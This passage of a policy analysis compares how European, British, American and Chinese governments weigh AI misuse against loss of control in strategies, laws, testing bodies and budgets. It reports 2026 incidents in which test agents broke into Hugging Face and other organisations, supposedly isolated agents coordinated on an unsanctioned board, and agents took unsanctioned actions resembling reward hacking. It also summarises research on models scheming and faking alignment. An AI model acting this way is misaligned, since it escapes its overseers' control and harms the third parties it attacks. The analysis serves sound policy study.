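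| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay might mean that the EU now ranks competitiveness above protection, or only that the rules were not ready. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law's stated aims are to reduce the regulatory burden and fix acknowledged implementation problems, which fits both explanations.

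There is good evidence that the rules were not ready. Companies would show compliance mainly by following technical standards, but the European bodies writing them had missed their deadlines. The Act also required the Commission to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, and its guidelines were still in draft in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A company selling recruitment software therefore could not be sure whether the duties applied to it or how to meet them. The Commission's original proposal in November 2025 tied the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, with fixed dates only as a limit. EU lawmakers replaced this mechanism with the fixed dates. They finished so late that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been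 published*.

Unfinished standards only partly explain the Omnibus, which also eases requirements for certain categories of business. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it as one strand of a wider package on digital rules. According to a summary by eTrade for all, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised such a package in her 2025 State of the Union speech, under the influence of Draghi's report. Days after that speech, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) called reviving the economy "our number one priority" and said that twelve such simplification proposals were saving companies about €17 billion a year.

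The EU probably needed a delay by August 2026 because standards were not ready, and it probably lightened duties at the same time to make Europe more competitive. Critics see the changes more as deregulation than as repair. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). Sarah Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, stresses that the EU kept some provisions on schedule, including those on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office gained a wider enforcement role.

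The Omnibus is therefore poor evidence of how the EU ranks catastrophic risk. The duties it postpones mostly protect people from unfair or faulty decisions about jobs, loans and schooling. If EU lawmakers changed their priorities, they gave growth more weight relative to individual rights. They left the rules on dangerous frontier models unchanged.

### Dependence

European officials most often justify spending on AI by the need for technological sovereignty. The American plan of January 2025 to ration AI chips, which the Trump administration dropped that May, gave them an early example of dependence because it offered some EU members freer access than others. In November 2026 von der Leyen cited two more examples, TRT Haber reported. The United States had limited foreign access to its most advanced models in June, and China had proposed export controls on model weights in October. She said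 that if Europe relies on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

This fear does not fit a choice between avoiding catastrophe and gaining an advantage. A European government could think a disaster very unlikely, have no hope of overtaking anyone, and still spend heavily on its own models. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that using the best foreign AI is worth 100 to Europe, and that losing access to it would leave 20. A weaker European model would be worth 60 after a cut-off and costs 15 to maintain. If *s* is the probability of a cut-off, then

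- relying on foreign AI is worth 100 − 80*s*
- relying on it with a European model in reserve is worth 85 − 40*s*.

The reserve model is worth having once *s*, the probability of a cut-off, is above 37.5%. The calculation doesn't include the probability of catastrophe or who leads. An official who thought a cut-off was 10% likely in 2024 and 40% likely after the American restrictions would therefore switch to supporting the reserve model, even if their values stayed the same.

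The same official has other ways to lower the risk. A guarantee of access that brought *s* back to 10% would make relying on foreign AI worth 92, more than the reserve model could be worth at any level of risk. Concern about the same risk can therefore lead European governments to want rules that bind foreign companies wherever they sell in Europe, shared access to foreign systems, or models of their own.

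Dependence also complicates Europe's interest in mutual restraint. Slower progress at the frontier would give European companies time to catch up and make a catastrophe less likely. But Washington and Beijing might enforce restraint by keeping the most capable systems to themselves, and cooperation in Root's RAND model similarly takes the form of nonproliferation. Europe could then be safer but more dependent, and its officials might reasonably prefer a disorderly race with several suppliers.

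*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) likewise considers European agency, economic strength and protection from AI shocks together. The independent experts who wrote it were not commissioned by any government or EU body. They left out military AI, although a cut-off might matter most there.

### Slowing a frontier that others build

Von der Leyen went further on risk in September 2026 than the Commission had in its Action Plan. Speaking to the European Parliament, she warned first of hacking by adversaries and then of self-improving models, which help to build more capable versions of themselves. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she also worried about loss of control, treating AI agents' escapes from the environments built to contain them as an early sign of worse to come. She said the heads of the most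 advanced companies thought it was time to slow such models, and that governments should be equally clear.

Von der Leyen's promises on frontier AI in her 2026 State of the Union speech were modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists the speech's initiatives, includes a meeting with the main frontier laboratories on how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and work with like-minded partners on evaluating models. She did not offer any limits in Europe. In the same speech, she asked for a massive increase in European computing power, which she linked to independence and national security, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen respalda ralentizar la IA de frontera* (2026).

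Because Europe is behind in AI, von der Leyen's call for a slower frontier is weak evidence of how Europe ranks its priorities. The change in her position since 2025 is still evidence about her beliefs. She relied on recent incidents and the companies' own warnings, so she may well have raised her estimate of the danger while still ranking growth first. Some Europeans thought she had borrowed that estimate. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that the rhetoric of Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought the larger problem was that Brussels had no credible answer for a system whose developers could not show that it would stay under human control.

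Her position on whether Europe needs its own frontier models is less settled. In 2025 she called European AI essential to the continent's independence. In September 2026 she said Europeans need not develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. In November she described access to the most advanced models as "a question of geopolitical power" and said Europe had to speed up in building them. The last two statements can both hold, since a country can profit from foreign models and still worry about losing them. She was also addressing legislators in September and, in November, journalists who had come to hear about Snabe's plan. Snabe, whose advice the Commission does not have to accept, gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*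 (2026).

A few days later, von der Leyen called for clear rules and for control to stay in people's hands. In the same sentence she also mentioned new skills for workers (Calea Europeană, *Von der Leyen*, 2026), so she may have meant control over AI at work more than control over a system that resists its operators.

### The United Kingdom: from extreme risk to opportunity

The British government talked about extreme risks earlier and more openly than the EU. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety, and he set up a state institute to test frontier models. But he also said Britain would not rush to regulate. The government's notice to Parliament that September, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), put "enormous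 opportunities" before "significant new risks".

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the new government repeated the plan in its first legislative programme. Six months later it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations by the investor Matt Clifford. Technology secretary Peter Kyle began his statement to the House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, with jobs, growth and public services, and said the government's ambition for them shaped its approach to AI. Clifford wanted Britain to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker", and proposed a state unit to secure a British stake in frontier AI.

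The government never introduced the bill. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that it had been dropped. The programme ministers announced in May 2026 contained 37 bills, none of them on frontier AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to "sovereign capability" and a bill on regulation for growth, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

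British ministers probably still feared extreme risks, since they kept paying for the tests. A minister said in a Lords debate (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*) that the AI Security Institute, which took that name in 2025, had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months against red lines that included self-replication and deception. No British law obliges a developer to stop if a model crosses one of those lines. Ministers seem to have become less willing to risk investment and American goodwill for such a law. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the AI bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

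The British government's refusal in September 2026 to support a ban on superintelligence is limited evidence of how it ranks AI outcomes. A British ban would have come close to restraining Britain while others continued, which even a government with Stag Hunt preferences, whose first choice is mutual restraint, ranks last. Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, is based in London, but its American owner could move the work elsewhere. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the MP Alex Sobel intended his bill as a first step towards international rules, and that ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security.

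UK ministers also presented AI safety as a source of economic growth. In its *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), the technology department expected a market for independent AI checks to increase trust and attract businesses. Like the Commission's "selling point", this reason to regulate would no longer hold if the checks became expensive.

### France: independence with foreign money

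President Emmanuel Macron gave a speech on European sovereignty at the Sorbonne in September 2017. The following March, the mathematician and legislator Cédric Villani applied the idea to AI in a report that urged France and Europe to do their utmost to remain independent of the American and Chinese leaders in the field. French governments have kept to that aim more consistently than British governments kept to theirs on extreme risk.

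France's AI strategy relies mainly on investment. In February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion for AI, mostly private money for data centres, and promoted France's nuclear electricity to the companies that would build them. Much of the money was foreign, including tens of billions from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. The data centres will give France computing power on its own soil and under its own law, but they need chips that European companies do not make, and the US government can still decide whether France gets the next generation.

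The armed forces ministry made the same compromise when it bought a classified AI supercomputer, cut off from the internet, from the French operator Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It has also turned to Mistral, the best-known French developer of large models, for software. For a defence ministry, independence seems to mean that no foreigner can read the data or switch the machine off, even if foreigners built parts of it. In NSPM-11, Trump demands almost the same of American vendors.

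French strategy documents devote much less space to loss of control than to investment. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, by linking existing public bodies under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. The "S" in INESIA stands for *sécurité*, which, like the Chinese *anquan*, can mean safety or security.

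### Brussels and the capitals

The clearest conflict between EU institutions and national governments came in November 2023, during the last negotiations on the AI Act. The Parliament wanted binding rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, and the French company Mistral had been lobbying against the rules. The three governments lost, though the final duties were lighter than the Parliament had wanted. French officials had put a domestic champion ahead of a safety rule that Brussels considered modest. This is credible evidence of their preference because the position isolated them late in the negotiations.

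Governments also disagree about what sovereignty requires. France wanted the EU's planned security certificate for cloud services to reserve its highest level for companies beyond the reach of foreign law, which would have excluded American providers. The Netherlands, Ireland and several others objected, and a 2024 draft left the condition out. France saw dependence on American companies as the risk, while its opponents worried more about higher prices and worse services.

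In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked EU member states for a pact against "gold-plating", the practice of adding national requirements to EU law. She was treating them as a source of red tape, although some of them had pressed hardest for lighter rules on AI.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the member states kept control of those areas. The Commission could therefore speak for Europe on the models that companies sell, but not on the military uses that the United States and China would most want an agreement to cover. An outside government would have to negotiate military uses with Paris, Berlin and the other capitals, and separately with London. If these governments fear dependence as much as their strategies suggest, they may want guaranteed access to the leading countries' AI systems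 in return for supporting an agreement.

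## Laws and regulators: action on misuse and on loss of control

Passing a law demands more of a government than adding a paragraph to a strategy, because companies lobby against laws, officials have to enforce them and courts can test them. Laws and the mandates of public testing bodies are therefore stronger evidence than strategies of which AI dangers a government will make sacrifices to reduce. Rules on loss of control are a better sign than rules on misuse that a government will accept restraint, since a government that fears only misuse can still put its own lead in AI first.

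The newest Western laws on frontier models treat misuse and loss of control almost equally. The difference is greater in other AI rules, which are far more numerous, and in what the US government asks its testing body to look for.

### Rules for frontier developers

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Loss of control is one of four systemic risks that the code requires developers to assess (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss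 of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals as possible causes.

Developers who sign the code must decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and they commit not to proceed with a model that exceeds the limit. This applies to loss of control in the same way as to weapons, and the weakness in both cases is that each company sets its own limits. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused, although the AI Act's underlying duties bind every developer that sells such a model in the EU.

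California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law counts such an incident only if the model did one of three things:

- gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
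- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Only the first is plainly misuse, and the other two describe a model acting without a person's direction, so California's law covers loss of control at least as fully as misuse. Large developers must also publish how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), loss of control is among the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report under SB 53. A federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

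New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions and gives developers less time to report an incident.

Chinese regulators give most of their attention to what AI systems publish. Their binding system centres on political content and gives little weight to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. To show that a chatbot meets the 2023 generative AI rules, companies use a standard that lists 31 risks to test for, including content that violates socialist values, discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. The committee that issued the standard, which later wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework, also asks developers in a general paragraph to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for the use of AI to make malware or biological weapons. None of these is among the 31 risks.

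| Rules | Misuse | Loss of control | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | One of four systemic risks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 (in force 2026) | Expert help with weapons | Evading control, or committing serious crimes without oversight | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
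| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | 72 hours |
| China's 2023 rules and 2024 test standard | Banned content; weapons and malware only in a general warning | Only in a general warning | Promptly, for illegal content |

None of these rules sets a level of danger at which every developer has to stop. They also do much less about near misses than about harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The injury condition also applies to theft of a model's weights, so the law is no stricter on misuse here. But near misses involving human criminals can come to light in other ways, such as police finding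 a terrorist's laboratory, while a model's failed attempt to escape may be seen only by its developer's staff.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of the EU, the United Kingdom and 18 other places that host no frontier developer. It found no binding duty to report near misses in any of them and, outside the EU, no binding duty in force that requires the company behind a model to report serious incidents. It also cites research that found three gaps in both SB 53 and the EU's rules: developers need not report near misses, nobody adds up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no procedure gives priority to incidents whose harm would be irreversible. These gaps matter more for loss of control than for misuse, because the early signs of loss of control are likely to be small.

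### What the testing bodies look for

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would work on the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all forms of misuse. It would have a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech.

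The institute's work changed less than Kyle's examples suggest. The institute still tests models for self-replication and deception, two of the red lines a minister described to the House of Lords, and it launched an alignment research fund a few months after the name change. Kyle himself said its work would not change. The new name was probably a message more to voters and the Trump administration than to the institute's researchers.

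The change went further in the United States, where competition with other countries replaced loss of control among the American institute's priorities. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also asked for tests of "system autonomy", which Lutnick left out. He also told CAISI to examine foreign AI systems for hidden flaws and influence. One of its first published evaluations compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and how often they repeated Beijing's positions.

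CAISI and the British institute test models with the developers' consent and cannot stop a release. Among the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the European AI Office, part of the Commission, has the power to act on what it finds. The Office divided its outside technical help on systemic risks into five contracts. One pays METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, to support the Office's methods for assessing loss of control.

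### Counting documents by risk

Four laws and three institutes are a small sample, and an analyst could have chosen others. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts risks across 684 American federal documents from CSET's AGORA database, dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. A language model classified each of 24 risks in each document as absent, mentioned in a few sentences, or accompanied by specific measures to reduce it.

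| Risk in federal documents | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |

By these figures, federal officials and legislators wrote about AI-assisted attacks and weapons three times as often as about AI with goals of its own, and they set out detailed measures on attacks and weapons almost five times as often.

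Some of these numbers are uncertain. The study's appendix swaps the descriptions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons. If the counts followed the descriptions rather than the labels, the figures for cyberattacks and weapons would be 160 and 62, which would widen the gap. The difference in depth is less certain than the difference in frequency, because recoding four of the 38 documents on AI's own goals as detailed would raise their share with detailed measures from 26% to 37%, close to the 43% for cyberattacks and weapons.

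The software is a further source of error. The researchers who built the coding system chose the model after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, the website for the full set of about 1,000 documents, warns that the model did not interpret the category "governance failure" well enough for the results to be usable. A similar misreading could explain an odd figure for "competitive dynamics", which covers the danger that racing leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. The model found this category in 251 documents, more than a third of the total. Few of the American strategies described earlier treat the race as a danger, so the model probably also counted documents that warn about losing it.

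The count also gives a minor bill that died in committee the same weight as an executive order, and it leaves out classified documents, where officials might discuss misuse or loss of control more frankly. Hung and colleagues measured how much attention each risk gets in federal documents, and they say that general laws may already cover some of the risks that get little attention.

American states show a sharper contrast. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports of 18 state committees on AI with a set of research papers. None of the committees mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that appears in 48% of the papers. About three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the papers. Half of the committees raised disinformation, and 44% raised fraud. They focused on everyday misuse and largely passed over disasters from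 either misuse or loss of control.

However, committee reports are a poor guide to later laws. The California report in the sample, from 2023, deals with the state's own use of generative AI. In 2025, a later expert group advised the state on frontier models and did discuss loss of control, which SB 53 then covered.

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, of which 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban an outcome. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Prohibitions on loss of control are more common, but nearly three-quarters of them come from the United Arab Emirates, whose non-binding AI ethics documents say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.

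Governments write many rules on ordinary misuse, such as fraud, manipulation and harm to children, though not on every kind of misuse. Their rules on misuse are also more often enforceable than their rules on loss of control. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability-based ones. Enforcement is scarce everywhere. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for a risk the instrument does not address to 3 for one it addresses with enforceable measures, and the average was 0.64.

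### Known enemies and old laws

Much of the pattern arises because governments have long dealt with poisoners, hackers and fraudsters. Schwab and colleagues found prohibitions most concentrated where a country already had suitable laws, such as criminal law or online safety rules. Four in five of the public bodies in their sample had been set up for another purpose before they took on general-purpose AI. Hung and colleagues found that risks that fit an established regulatory category, such as privacy or system security, tend to appear more often in federal documents.

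Few dangers are covered by more law than biological weapons, but almost no AI rules address them. This is probably because making a biological weapon is already a crime, with or without a chatbot's help, so a legislature gains little by banning it again. Counts of AI documents therefore understate what governments do about misuse. Loss of control has no comparable body of older law, so the real gap between action on misuse and action on loss of control is probably wider than the documents suggest.

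Thin evidence is also easier to accept when the adversary is familiar. Paul Scharre had called all three dangers in Biden's 2023 order somewhat speculative, but American policy after 2025 still addressed AI help with weapons and cyberattacks, while the tests for self-replication were dropped. Officials already knew that some people want biological weapons and had only to believe that AI might help them, whereas loss of control required them to believe that the AI system itself might become the adversary.

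### Evidence, thresholds and an owner

The evidence for loss of control is weaker than its place in the EU code might suggest. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experiments on eight properties that an AI system might need to escape control and resist correction. They assessed whether each experiment measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They called loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a judgment about the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

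The findings vary by model property. Seven assessments cover strategic deception, and several independent experiments found models that appeared to scheme or to fake agreement with their developers' aims, but usually under artificial instructions. Two experiments on autonomous replication gave conflicting results. The soundest study of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and when it is being tested, found evidence against it. No experiment scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world.

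Three of the six researchers, including Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so they had little motive to play down the danger. The researchers warn against reading too much into the verdict. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. For the most dangerous abilities, a responsible researcher cannot run a realistic test, so there may be no strong evidence until after an accident. An official who insists on "demonstrable" risks, as Lutnick did, will therefore find misuse better supported, even if the two dangers are equally large.

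Thresholds raise a similar difficulty. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control: a categorical ban in the Emirates, limits on self-replication and a kill switch in the Australian state of New South Wales, human approval for critical actions in India, and the EU code's commitment not to proceed. These approaches have no common trigger, and no prohibition in the sample specifies the capability level at which it takes effect.

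Researchers do not agree on how to define loss of control either. Uuk and colleagues cite a scheme with three degrees. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control does great harm but people can still end it, and "strict" loss of control does great harm that people can hardly end. A regulator could set a threshold for deviations now, but it would then receive many reports of minor malfunctions. A threshold for strict loss of control would be reached only when it was too late to act.

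No ministry is clearly responsible for responding to a loss of control over AI. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated how useful various government powers would be in imagined AI crises, and whether officials could use them in time without special preparation. They found that existing institutions could partly handle crises involving biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 powers they rated had no substitute, so the response could fail if one were missing. The exercise was a small pilot in which the researchers made the ratings themselves, at most twice for each power, and they say they do not hold strongly to the results. In their example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers tonight, it is unclear which agency would notice, which would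 be in charge and what law would let it order a shutdown.

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. An official who thought loss of control would become possible in 2030 would have to leave it out, however severe they expected it to be.

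### Companies and doubters

Industry resistance explains why rules on development are weak, but not, by itself, why rules on loss of control are weaker than rules on misuse. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version without that ban, closer to California's law. The ban would have covered weapons as well as crimes a model commits on its own, so the industry's victory weakened the law against both misuse and loss of control.

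A government can address misuse by punishing fraudsters and terrorists, and companies that sell AI will often support such laws because the burden falls on someone else. But only the developer can prevent a model from escaping its control, so any serious rule on loss of control has to restrict how companies train, test and use their systems. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's AI committee came from industry and only three from civic groups. A committee with such advisers would hear a great deal about the drawbacks of restricting developers.

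Some officials doubt that AI will ever escape control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing for policymakers, describes three competing views of AI. It may be hype, a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades, or a path to systems more capable than people. Loss of control calls for urgent new rules only on the third view, but people who hold any of the three could support laws against AI-assisted fraud. The briefing also blames the division of government bodies by sector, since AI risks cut across sectors.

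Doubt about loss of control cannot be the whole explanation, because California's legislature would hardly have put the danger in a binding law if it thought it imaginary. Surveys are needed to show how officials rank these threats, but the laws suggest that many of them accept loss of control as a possibility. In the terms used earlier, their estimate of *p* is above zero but too low, or too uncertain, to change what they choose.

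### After the agents got out

Events in 2026 tested these explanations. If governments had held back for lack of evidence, real incidents should have led them to act. If they had held back because no agency was responsible and no law was suitable, they should have turned to the closest existing agency. If industry resistance had stopped them, the likely result was voluntary promises, and if deep doubt had, they should have done almost nothing.

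In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Schwab and colleagues report that the British institute recorded 19 instances in ten test runs of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

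These incidents gave officials some of the evidence that the laboratory studies lacked, because the agents attacked real systems. They still fell far short of strict loss of control. METR thought the agents in July were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. This resembles reward hacking, where a system pursues a good score instead of the intended task. Uuk and colleagues had already found weak but consistent evidence of that behaviour. METR's account contains no evidence that the agents sought power for its own sake.

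Washington's first response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation is weaker evidence of a response than it seems, because Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Senator Hawley, whose bill would have the Department of Energy study loss of control, opened a separate inquiry into the attack in September.

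The day before the FTC's confirmation, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. In early October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Washington and Beijing also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

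The accord deals with how companies control AI inside their own laboratories, where the July incidents began, whereas Trump's June order dealt with what attackers might do with the cyber abilities of models that companies were about to release. The president had recently dismissed calls for AI guardrails, so the accord is some movement towards treating loss of control as a problem for government.

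The change did not include binding requirements. Earlier in 2026, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, the Congressional Research Service reports. So the US government compelled a company to act when it worried about what a model could do for hackers, but sought a voluntary accord after models had broken into other people's computers on their own. The companies had by then become less hostile to rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, Reuters reported. That makes industry resistance a less convincing excuse for a voluntary accord, although a company that supports regulation in general may still oppose a particular bill.

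The European Commission had stronger tools. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the code of practice, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including any case in which a model copies out its own weights. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers agents running in a test of an unreleased model, which would leave the Commission weakest in incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

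California's law has a similar gap. A break-in that injures nobody does not meet its injury condition, and its deception clause applies only if the developer finds that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nineteen minor incidents in ten test runs would not together count as a reportable incident.

The absence of new binding rules by early October is weak evidence of what governments want, because legislation is slow. Several of the enacted federal documents in Hung and colleagues' collection took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. The form of the American response is more informative than its speed, because the president can order companies to act within days, and his administration had already done so over cyber capabilities.

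The incidents therefore narrowed the gap between misuse and loss of control more in regulators' attention than in binding law. China may be the first to go further, as it is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. A standard for agents sold to customers would still not settle what a company must do with a model it has not released. For those models, governments so far rely on what developers tell them.

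## Public budgets and chip exports

Governments could rely less on what developers tell them if they paid for more checks of their own. How much they spend on those checks, compared with making AI more capable or putting it into the armed forces, is firmer evidence of their priorities than their strategies are, because the choice requires giving something up. The same is true of decisions to sell chips to a rival or refuse them. However, the sums are harder to compare than they look.

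### What governments pay for safety work

Britain pays the most. Its technology department, DSIT (2025), gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, to keep its work at the current level. The £60 million is about $80 million at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by a conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026).

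The American centre, CAISI, has much less. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, $55 million for AI in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to House appropriators. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current funding at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. They say the increase would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysing Chinese models. It would also pay for efforts to speed up innovation and strengthen American "technological and marketplace dominance". They do not say how the money would be divided between these two purposes, so an unspecified part of the $28 million would go to relative advantage.

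The same request would cut NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Officials do seem to want what CAISI produces, since they would raise its small budget while shrinking the agency around it. IFP, a Washington think tank, still considers CAISI badly underfunded. It argues that for the price of one F-35A fighter, the government could properly anticipate and respond to AI developments that matter for national security.

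The best available figure for the EU is a headcount. The Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each of the 40 costs €150,000 a year (an assumed figure), the unit costs €6 million a year, or about $7 million at roughly $1.15 to the euro. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was expanding the Office in July 2026, within days of record EU investment in AI infrastructure.

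No comparable Chinese figure seems to be public. Several ministries have laboratories that test models, and companies pay for much of the checking required by the rules on generative AI, so the spending is spread across budgets that nobody adds up.

### What they pay for everything else

The largest American sums are military. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), officials asked Congress for $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy":

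- $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them
- $46.0 billion for AI computing infrastructure, much of it government-owned
- $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified
- $0.5 billion for projects that bring AI quickly into intelligence reports, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance.

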